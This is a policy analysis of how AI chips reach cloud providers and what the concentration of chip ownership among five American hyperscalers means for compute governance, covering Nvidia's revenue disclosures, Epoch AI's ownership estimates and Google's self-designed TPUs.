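# Cloud providers as the main buyers of AI chips, and what this means for policy

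## How AI chips are bought, and why governments look to the buyers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known supplier is Nvidia, an American chip designer, which reported $107.6 billion in revenue from data centre products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year before. Few users of AI own such chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. All of them except Meta rent out part of what they own.

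A government that wants to know who is training powerful AI systems, or to keep such systems from a rival, could write rules for every AI developer and user, or only for the few companies that own the machines. The second option looks far easier. How much easier it is in practice depends on how chips get from their makers to their users, because the company that pays for a chip is often not the company that uses it.

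### From designer to tenant

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for graphics and now used for much of the world's AI work, but other companies manufacture them. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company pays TSMC of Taiwan or Samsung of South Korea to produce the silicon in foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble, package and test the product. Nvidia also has to commit to supply and capacity long before it sells anything. Nvidia (2026) reported that these commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to 26 July.

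Nvidia sells and delivers its chips to direct customers. These are often server makers, which build the chips into racks, though some cloud companies and AI developers also buy directly. Indirect customers, often cloud companies, buy the finished servers from the direct customers.

Nvidia sorts its revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer, which limits what a regulator can learn from the seller. In the quarter to July 2026, $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. But in its *Segment Information* for the previous fiscal year, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

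Once the racks reach a data centre, the buyer holds the chips for as long as it runs them. Some buyers are hyperscalers, the few companies with data centres at the largest scale. The term usually covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. Others are neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia named three hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and two neoclouds (CoreWeave and Nebius) as the first places to run racks of its newest system, Vera Rubin.

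The last company in the chain is the tenant, which rents computing power from the owner of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all of their computing power. A tenant sends its instructions over a network, an arrangement that export lawyers call remote access. Money passes from the tenant to the cloud company, then to the server maker, Nvidia and the foundry. The chips move in the opposite direction but stay with the cloud company, so the tenant never has them.

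Actual deals are more complicated than this. A separate company may own the building. At a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, SB Energy will be the landlord and OpenAI will lease the data centres for 20 years. Nvidia, whose hardware will fill the site, has guaranteed part of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion. Under a scheme from mid-2026, some smaller cloud companies also buy Nvidia's systems while Nvidia commits, typically for six years, to rent capacity back from them until they find tenants who pay more. Those commitments stood at $36 billion in July. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Outside investors own a share of some data centres through joint ventures. A law that puts duties on "the buyer" has to specify which of these companies that is.

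### Two ways of measuring computing power

AI chips differ too much in performance for a simple count to measure total computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip of the early 2020s. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The TPUv7, a chip designed by Google, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak performance, and real workloads fall short of that peak by different amounts on different chips.

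American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 8,000. It would score the same if it performed 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so a designer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision. TPP helps determine whether exporting a particular chip requires a licence. The controls on China also take account of performance density and of how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips. H100-equivalents, by contrast, are used to add up the computing power of all the chips a company owns.

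### The case for governing AI through chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for governing AI through the hardware it runs on in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nineteen people wrote the paper, several of them at OpenAI, which such rules would bind. They begin with the importance of computing power. The amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, and developers kept paying for more because it reliably produced more capable models.

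Algorithms, data and skilled people matter too, but governments struggle to control them. Once an algorithm is published, it can't be withdrawn from the people who have copied it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are different in four respects.

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs permits, a large power supply and a building that is visible in satellite images. But finding the building is not enough to identify AI work, because most large data centres also do other work, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart.

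Chips can also be withheld. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging it, and only one tenant can use a chip at a time. Unlike talent, chips can be counted, and an inspector can check their specifications. Finally, very few firms carry out the critical steps in the chip supply chain. In 2024 TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depended on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs.

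A government could use these properties to see who is building what, to direct computing power towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules by cutting off whoever breaks them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the dangers, including leaks of commercial secrets and a regulator with too much power.

They also acknowledge what could make the approach fail. Every year, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given ability, and some powerful models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training computation of GPT-4. They reply that whoever has the most chips will still have the most capable models, as long as scaling keeps improving them. This is a good reply for dangers that appear first in the largest models, but it doesn't help once a dangerous ability requires little computing power. Three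 of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, concede in a shorter statement, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), that controls on computing power may be the wrong tool for small specialised models.

### What few buyers add, and what they take away

The tightest bottlenecks in this argument are in chipmaking, but there are two reasons to regulate the buyers as well as TSMC and Nvidia. First, a condition on a sale applies only once, before the chip leaves the seller, whereas the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant at any time. Second, a cloud company knows which customers it bills, while Nvidia has to estimate where many of its chips end up.

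In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) base a scheme of oversight on this position. They model it on banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers and keep records that help the state trace dirty money. There are far fewer companies able to host the training of the largest models than there are banks, and each typically serves several AI developers, so an inspector can learn about several developers by visiting one company. Cloud companies already have to report child abuse material and comply with data protection law, and they spend heavily on security. A hyperscaler already employs compliance staff who can take on a new duty, whereas a small firm would have to hire them.

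The billing records are the strongest part of the case. Cloud companies charge for chips by periods that range from seconds to months. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours rented and an assumed rate of use gives a fair estimate of how much computation a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Very few customers rent on that scale, so the billing records alone narrow the search to a handful of customers. Patterns of network traffic help to distinguish training a model from its everyday use. Unless the customer opens its code and data, the cloud company cannot tell from these records what the model learned from or whether it passed a safety test. A customer who splits the work among several cloud companies may also stay under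 the threshold in each company's records.

Having few buyers also creates problems for governments. If five companies own 70% of the world's AI computing power, each holds a seventh of the total on average, so one false report could mislead a government about that much of it. These companies are also hard to punish. A regulator can close one of thousands of banks for breaking the rules, but a government that shut down a hyperscaler would interrupt services that much of its own economy runs on. The companies know this, and it gives them influence when the rules are being written. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful firms may try to turn regulation to their own ends, and that cloud companies profit from granting too much access. They want the state to decide who may rent computing power and the companies only to carry out its decisions, but the state would still rely on the companies'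 own records.

Those records are least trustworthy when the cloud company has a stake in the customer or is its own customer. Google runs its own AI laboratory on its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have had close financial ties with Anthropic and OpenAI. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. They propose outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for cloud companies, and they would treat a company's internal use like a customer's. These remedies are sensible, but they bring back much of the inspection work that dealing with only a few buyers was supposed to avoid.

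### Measures and their coverage

The measures that act on buyers are of five main kinds, and governments often combine them:

- Export licences, which are government permissions to send a controlled chip abroad or to move it between or within foreign countries. The seller may be the one who applies, but much depends on the buyer: US rules cover sales to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, for example. An end-use control is a variant that requires a licence because of what the chip will do, wherever it is going.
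- Purchase priorities, which oblige a seller to serve certain buyers first. The GAIN AI Act, which the US Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, was a proposal of this kind.
- Location limits, which cap how much of its computing power a buyer may install in a given country or outside its own.
- Customer checks, or know-your-customer rules, which make a cloud company establish who its tenants are.
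- Reporting duties, which may apply to large clusters of chips, to large training runs by tenants, or to each transfer of chips, which Sastry and colleagues suggest recording in an international registry.

Licences, priority rules and location limits govern who holds chips and where. They do not cover cloud customers, who rent chips rather than hold them, unless the law treats remote access as a kind of export. Customer checks and reporting requirements are designed to address how chips are used.

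A rule's coverage is the share of the world's AI computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, that belongs to the companies it binds. On Epoch AI's figures from April 2026, a duty on all five American hyperscalers would cover over 70%. Limiting the duty to companies that rent out chips would exclude Meta's share.

A high coverage figure can mislead because it counts everything owned by a company subject to the rule, even if the rule applies only to the part it rents to foreigners. The uncovered share can also matter even when it is small. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The training run in Heim and colleagues' example uses 60,000 H100s, or 0.3% of that. A rule with 99% coverage would therefore leave out enough computing power for three such runs at once. This hardly matters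 to a government that wants a general view of the industry, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to stop a single determined developer.

The reach of any rule on buyers depends on four things. The first is which companies it binds, and whether it binds them as importers of chips, as owners or as firms that rent out computing power. The second is what share of the world's computing power those companies own. The third is whether they can see who their customers are and roughly what those customers are doing, and whether the government can see this too. The fourth is where demand can go instead. Heim and colleagues expect a country that acts alone to drive some customers, including the riskiest ones, to places with less scrutiny. Demand can also move without crossing a border, to a neocloud too small to be covered by the rule or to chips that a large company designs for itself.

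## Nvidia's customers: how concentrated the buying is

Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The other $47.5 billion came from a group Nvidia calls "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", which includes neoclouds, AI developers, ordinary companies and national computing projects. These figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automatic summary of the results that Nvidia filed with the US markets regulator. They are consistent with Nvidia's own earlier numbers. Nvidia's August table of quarterly revenue lists the second group at $16.1 billion a year earlier, and the 195% growth reported in the summary would bring that to $47.4 billion.

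The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices, according to US newspaper reports cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges.

### The hyperscalers' share since 2024

Nvidia introduced these two categories in May 2026 and recalculated the previous two years to match. It defined Hyperscale as the public clouds and "the world's largest consumer internet companies". The next quarter, it moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and recalculated the earlier figures again. The difference between the two versions is therefore what that company spent.

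| Quarter ending | Data centre revenue ($ billion) | Hyperscale share, first version | Hyperscale share, revised version | Spending by the company that moved ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 22.6 | 47% | 48% | 0.2 |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | 40% | 51% | 2.8 |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | 44% | 51% | 2.2 |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 54% | 56% | 0.9 |
| April 2025 | 39.1 | 45% | 57% | 4.7 |
| July 2025 | 41.1 | 58% | 59% | 0.3 |
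| October 2025 | 51.2 | 59% | 69% | 4.8 |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 54% | 68% | 8.4 |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 50% | 57% | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | – | 55% | – |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | – | 56% | – |

Under either version of Nvidia's list of hyperscalers, their share was higher in late 2025 than in early 2024, then fell back in early 2026. Moving one company into the Hyperscale category raised that category's share for the quarter to January 2026 from 54% to 68%. The company spent $18.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended that month, which is 9% of Nvidia's data centre revenue and about as much as Epoch AI attributes to Amazon or to Google. A law that used Nvidia's first list would have missed this company.

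Before May 2026, Nvidia gave investors only a rough share for its largest customers, and the group of companies it counted varied. In most quarters, according to remarks collected by Epoch AI, Nvidia gave the share for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, it gave the share for its top five customers, which adds Meta. These figures are inconsistent with the later tables. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia put the large cloud providers at just under 50%, but the first version of the table gives 45% for Hyperscale, which should be the wider group because it includes Meta. The old group probably contained a company that the first version of Hyperscale left out. Combining all these figures into one series would therefore produce rises and falls that come from relabelling.

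Within the revised series the recent movement is clear enough. Data centre revenue grew by $56.4 billion between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026, and hyperscalers supplied $25.0 billion of that, or 44%. The investor Tunguz read the July 2026 figures as the first time that neoclouds had supplied most of the growth. Nvidia's table shows the smaller customers doing so a quarter earlier, when they supplied $12.1 billion of the $12.9 billion increase, and many of them are not neoclouds. In the latest quarter the hyperscalers were ahead again, with $11.4 billion of an $18.6 billion increase. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expects the other customers to make up roughly half of the data centre business, as Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*

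### Who "Customer A" is

The press often quotes another set of percentages, from Nvidia's annual and quarterly reports. Listed American companies have to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue. Nvidia does this without naming the customers, sometimes using labels such as "Customer A". For the fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia reported that one direct customer provided 22% of its total revenue and another 14%. A year earlier, three direct customers provided 12%, 11% and 11%, and the year before that only one passed the threshold, with 13%.

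The two direct customers that buy over a third of Nvidia's output may be intermediaries rather than technology giants. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and other intermediaries, such as Foxconn (the trading name of Hon Hai), Dell and Supermicro. A server maker builds machines for several cloud companies, each of which may also buy from other server makers. A direct customer that accounts for 22% of Nvidia's revenue may therefore be passing chips to all five hyperscalers and to dozens of smaller firms.

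Nvidia's largest direct customer in fiscal 2026, Customer A, accounted for 22% of revenue, or about $47.5 billion. By Nvidia's figures, all customers with headquarters in Taiwan together accounted for $42.3 billion and all those in China for $19.7 billion, so Customer A must have its headquarters in the United States. That rules out Hon Hai and Wistron, which are Taiwanese, and leaves an American server maker or a cloud company that buys directly, as some do. A server maker is a sensible first guess, but the figures don't confirm it.

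The 22% and the hyperscalers' 56% cannot be added, because the first is a share of total revenue and the second is a share of data centre revenue only. The same chip can also be counted twice, once for the server maker that paid Nvidia and once for the cloud company that bought the finished server. Only the figure for direct customers comes from invoices. Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and its internal sales data to estimate how much its indirect customers buy.

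### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

None of these disclosures shows how much computing power any one company owns. Epoch AI estimates this from several kinds of evidence, starting with the number of chips sold, which it works out mainly from chip designers' revenue and average prices. It then uses Nvidia's remarks about large customers as a limit on how much the hyperscalers could have bought in total.

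Epoch AI divides that total among the companies using estimates from financial and industry analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for 5.6%. Data centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of total revenue is roughly 21% of data centre revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

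The analysts' figures stop around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025. Epoch therefore checks the figures against the companies' capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, up from $11 billion in 2024. Amazon spent the most, but a large minority of its spending went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

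For example, analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Nvidia reported $193.7 billion of that revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026, so Meta's share would be $21 billion, or 30% of Meta's capital spending. That would mean the share of Meta's budget going to Nvidia had fallen since 2024, in a year when Meta was expanding mainly for AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the estimate to about 13%, which is $25 billion, or 35% of the budget. This check against capital spending works less well for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on chips of their own design.

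Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7 to 8%. It then converts these shares into numbers of chips, adjusting for the fact that hyperscalers reportedly pay 5 to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* their discount, the number of chips they get per dollar rises by a factor of (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*). With *h* at one half, a 5% discount gives a factor of 1.03 and a 10% discount gives 1.06. Epoch AI also runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, to give each estimate a margin of error.

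The evidence is more direct for some other owners. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used the GPUs and power added that year to calculate that each of those chips drew about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. CoreWeave later reported 850 megawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs by then, or 852,000 H100-equivalents, allowing for the higher power use of newer chips and for some not yet installed. To check this, Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the working chips by typical rental prices and got $4.9 billion in revenue for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

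No such check exists for the hyperscalers. Their joint share is fairly reliable because it is based on Nvidia's statements, but their individual shares come from a few analysts' estimates, extrapolated across a year of very fast growth. When Epoch AI tried to derive Nvidia purchases from capital spending alone, it got 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. Oracle's share before 2025 depends largely on a single estimate from Omdia. A regulator could use these numbers to decide which companies a rule should name, but they are too rough to set a precise cap on any one company.

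### Five companies, 71%

Epoch AI finds that the five companies together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These figures include chips from all the designers Epoch AI tracks.

Epoch AI has also given the share as "over 60%" and as two-thirds. The figures differ partly because they cover different chips and dates. The five companies own around 60% of Nvidia's chips. Their share of all AI chips is higher because Google and Amazon keep almost all the chips they design, and because Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the main buyers from AMD, Nvidia's nearest American rival in GPUs. That share also rose from 63% to 71% in under two years, passing two-thirds along the way.

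Smuggling is the best-known gap in these data. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese owners exclude chips that reached mainland China in breach of US export controls, which it estimates separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for the Nvidia computing power China has bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, so the smuggled amount may well be larger. This hardly affects the hyperscalers' 71% share. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia originally sold them to someone, and most appear to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that none came from sales Nvidia had attributed to its largest customers. If that is right, smuggling only makes the remaining 29% harder to trace.

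About a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of this share by owner. Dozens of neoclouds may hold most of it. Many of these neoclouds overlap with what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that national governments promote and private firms usually own. Sovereign AI provided 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

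The age of the 71% estimate is now a bigger problem. Nvidia has sold $271.9 billion of data centre products in the three quarters since January 2026, compared with $193.7 billion in the whole previous fiscal year. Hyperscalers bought 56% of these, down from 64% the year before on the same categories. A large part of the world's AI computing power is therefore newer than the estimate, and a larger share of the Nvidia part has gone to other buyers. Purchases of Google's and Amazon's own chips have the opposite effect, raising the hyperscalers' share of the total.

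### Concentrated enough for a regulator, but not for merger law

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. Squaring gives large companies far more weight than small ones. A market with a single company scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal companies scores 100.

With Oracle at 7.5%, Epoch AI's shares for 2025 add up to 59.5% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Their squares are:

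21² + 13² + 9² + 9² + 7.5² = 441 + 169 + 81 + 81 + 56 = 828

The other 40.5% adds almost nothing to the index if it is split among very many small buyers, and more if it is split among a few big ones. If four of them each had 9.4%, the share of the unnamed company that Nvidia reclassified, and a fifth bought the rest, the index would be about 1,190. The true value should lie between that figure and the value with very many small buyers.

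The 2023 US Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index; the previous guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. Even on the less favourable assumption, the buying of Nvidia's chips scores 828, which is well below both thresholds and about what twelve equal buyers would produce. On the selling side, Nvidia's share of more than 90% of data centre GPUs in 2024 contributes over 8,100 points by itself.

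Ownership of all AI chips is more concentrated than the buying of Nvidia's. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world total, which adds 625 points to the index. The other four hyperscalers hold about 46% between them, which would add 529 points even if their shares were equal. The index for ownership is therefore at least about 1,150, still below the threshold.

A low score doesn't rule out regulating through buyers, because the index is meant for merger law, where the concern is whether a few companies can move prices. A regulator who wants information or compliance needs to know how many companies it must deal with to reach a given share of the chips. Five companies account for 71%. CoreWeave would add about four percentage points and xAI nearly three, bringing the total to about 78%. After that, each further company adds much less, and the regulator would have to find dozens of firms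 in many countries to get from 78% to 95%. Reaching these smaller buyers would be the hard part, and they may be the ones that matter if the aim is to stop chips from reaching a particular user.

### Whether the large buyers can press Nvidia on price

A handful of customers who provide over half of a company's revenue might seem able to dictate terms to it. Economists call this buyer power, meaning the ability to get a lower price than a small buyer could. It matters to policy because a government may be tempted to use the buyers' influence over Nvidia, for instance by expecting them to insist on security features in the chips.

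Nvidia's profits suggest that hyperscalers have little power over its prices. In the latest quarter Nvidia's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year before. The reported discount of 5 to 10% makes little difference to this margin. Suppose hyperscalers accounted for half of sales and paid 10% less than everyone else. If the average price were $100, they would pay about $95 and the others about $105. With direct costs of $25, Nvidia would still earn a margin of about 74% on sales to hyperscalers, against 76% on the rest. The reported discount is on complete servers, so some of it may come out of the server makers' profits instead of Nvidia's.

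Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Rising costs seem a likelier reason than customers bargaining harder. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that higher costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the coming fiscal year.

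Nvidia has given some customers longer to pay. In the quarter to July 2026, its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, after two years between 43 and 46. Tunguz fears that Nvidia is lending to buyers who cannot finance their own growth. Kress instead attributed the change to longer payment terms for "certain investment-grade customers" with large agreements covering several quarters, which suggests that the buyers are financially stronger. The concession is small either way, because at an interest rate of 5% a year, an average of 15 more days of credit across all sales is worth about 0.2% of the price.

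The main reason for this weakness is scarcity. In August Kress told investors that revenue would grow by about 70% in the next fiscal year, and Nvidia (2026) called this "a supply-constrained outlook". If a hyperscaler holds back orders to get a better price, a competitor will take the chips, and the hyperscaler will lose the tenants who would have rented them. The five would have more bargaining power if they acted together, but an agreement among competing buyers to force down a price would break competition law. Google and Amazon have the best alternative because they design their own chips, yet Epoch AI finds that both were still buying large quantities of Nvidia's chips in 2025.

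Scarcity may not last, but Nvidia has made large commitments to suppliers in the expectation that demand will continue. secwatch.observer puts these commitments at $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion in July. The products Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost it about $29 billion, so at that rate the commitments would cover more than three years, though less if sales grow as planned. The contracts reserve factory capacity and components that a rival chip designer would need, which strengthens Nvidia while demand is high. But if the largest customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers, and the customers' bargaining position would quickly improve.

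### Nvidia's support for smaller clouds

Epoch AI writes that Nvidia cultivates neoclouds, partly by investing in them, to prevent a few powerful customers from dominating the market. This has worked with CoreWeave, at least in terms of size. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

The sums available for such support have grown quickly. Nvidia spent $18.6 billion on securities that are not publicly traded, mostly stakes in private companies, in the three months to April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q*, up from $0.6 billion in the same months of 2025. Its holdings of this kind nearly doubled in the quarter to $43.4 billion, and it also held $39 billion in listed companies. Both totals cover many kinds of business, so they indicate how much Nvidia can invest, not how much the neoclouds have received.

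Nvidia's promises to smaller cloud companies may matter more than its shares in them. A small cloud company has trouble borrowing to buy chips that nobody has agreed to rent, and Nvidia removes much of the lender's risk by promising to rent the capacity itself. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Of that, $390 billion is owed to suppliers, which leaves about $150 billion for customers, presumably including the rental agreements with smaller clouds and the guarantee for the Ohio campus. If no one else rents the capacity, Nvidia will have to pay for the use of its own chips, so part of the demand from smaller clouds depends on Nvidia's own credit.

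This policy makes it awkward for a government to regulate through buyers, because the government benefits from having few of them and Nvidia wants many, so that none is indispensable. When Nvidia helps finance a neocloud, some computing power goes to a firm outside the five largest owners, usually one with a smaller compliance staff and a shorter record. Nvidia also decides who gets scarce chips first, so a rule that binds only the five largest owners leaves Nvidia much of the choice over who the next owners will be.

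## Google: the largest owner makes most of its own chips

Nvidia has far less influence over Google, the largest owner of AI chips. Around three quarters of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents come from tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rely mainly on Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The range is wide partly because Epoch has to estimate the number of chips from the revenue of Broadcom, the American chip company that supplies them to Google.

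Spending on chips is a poor measure of how much computing power Google owns. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $12 to 13 billion for TPU chips in 2025. Google's estimated 9% share of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes to about $17 billion over roughly the same period, so it probably paid Nvidia more than it paid Broadcom, even though TPUs provide most of its computing power. The two sums aren't fully comparable, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, while the full cost of Google's TPU data centres was probably several times the cost of the chips. But a regulator who ranked owners by their payments for chips would put Microsoft first, because it paid about $41 billion to Nvidia alone.

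### How a TPU reaches Google

Google designs the architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom helps prepare the design for manufacturing, arranges production and sells the finished chips to Google. TSMC has been the foundry. A photograph in heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* shows that a TPUv7 combines several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Google received about 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, and some analysts expected more than 4 million in 2026.

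Google pays Broadcom for these chips, but there is no open market in them, since Broadcom builds them to Google's design and can't sell them to the highest bidder. Long-term contracts set the supply years ahead. In an April 2026 filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. It also agreed to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031.

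Whether a rule affects Google's chips therefore depends on how it is worded. A duty to report every purchase of AI chips would probably cover Google's payments to Broadcom, but a duty to report purchases from chip designers might not, because Google is the designer. A rule that gives some buyers priority over others has no effect on these chips while Google is their only buyer.

### What a regulator would learn from each kind of rule

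A regulator with a complete register of Nvidia's sales, including the final owner of every chip, would see a little over 1 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents. For 2025, the register would show Google level with Amazon and behind Microsoft and Meta. Adding AMD's sales would hardly help, since Epoch AI knows of no major purchases of AMD's AI chips by Google.

A register of foundry output would include the silicon in every TPU. TSMC could tell TPUs from other products because each design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits. But TSMC's customer is Broadcom, which also supplies custom chips to other companies. The register would count pieces of silicon rather than finished chips, so the regulator would need to know how many pieces go into each chip and how many fail during production. Above all, a foundry does not know which data centre a chip ends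 up in, which has become important now that some TPUs go to Google's customers instead of Google.

An export licence requirement based on performance applies to TPUs as it does to any other chip. The TPUv7 has a higher total processing performance than the H100, so any minimum score that covers the H100 also covers the TPUv7. Google needs permission to send TPUs to its own data centre in a country subject to the requirement, even though it isn't selling them. But the government learns nothing from this requirement about TPUs that Google installs inside the United States, and it learns about foreign tenants who use those TPUs over a network only if the rule also treats remote access as an export.

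A duty on whoever possesses the chips would cover all 5 million H100-equivalents. Unlike a rule on purchases, it would also cover chips already running when it comes into force. The regulator would depend on what Google declares, but could check this against Broadcom's deliveries and the electricity that Google's data centres use.

Even with a truthful declaration, the regulator would know Google's total computing power but little about how it is used. Epoch AI divides that total among Google DeepMind (the company's AI laboratory), other internal uses and cloud customers, but cannot say which takes the most. AI features in search and the selection of advertisements also need a great deal of computing power. Heim and colleagues' method of finding large training runs relies on billing records, but an internal team may never receive a bill. To find such runs at Google DeepMind, the most capable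 laboratory inside a hyperscaler, the regulator would need Google to record which teams used which chips and for how long.

### How coverage falls when a rule counts only purchases from outside designers

At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned 14.2 million H100-equivalents, or 71% of the roughly 20 million worldwide.

A rule that counts only chips bought from outside designers leaves out the TPUs, at almost 4 million H100-equivalents. The five companies' covered holdings fall to about 10.2 million, and coverage drops from 71% to 51%:

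(14.2 − 4.0) / 20 = 0.51

Coverage would be about 56% at the low end of Epoch AI's range for TPUs and just under 49% at the high end. Leaving out Amazon's own chips as well would lower it by another five percentage points for every million H100-equivalents.

Google's own share falls from 25% to about 5%, so the world's largest owner would appear only slightly bigger than CoreWeave. A size threshold meant to exempt companies like CoreWeave from the rule might then exempt Google too.

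The regulator might not notice the problem, because if its statistics leave out TPUs, both the five companies' total and the world total fall by 4 million. The world total then appears to be 16 million instead of 20 million, and the five companies seem to hold 10.2 million of it. That is 64%, which looks like only a modest fall from 71%.

### Google starts selling TPUs

Until 2026, Google owned every TPU and outsiders could only rent them, so a rule on chip possession could cover all TPUs by binding Google alone. That is changing quickly as other companies start to own TPUs.

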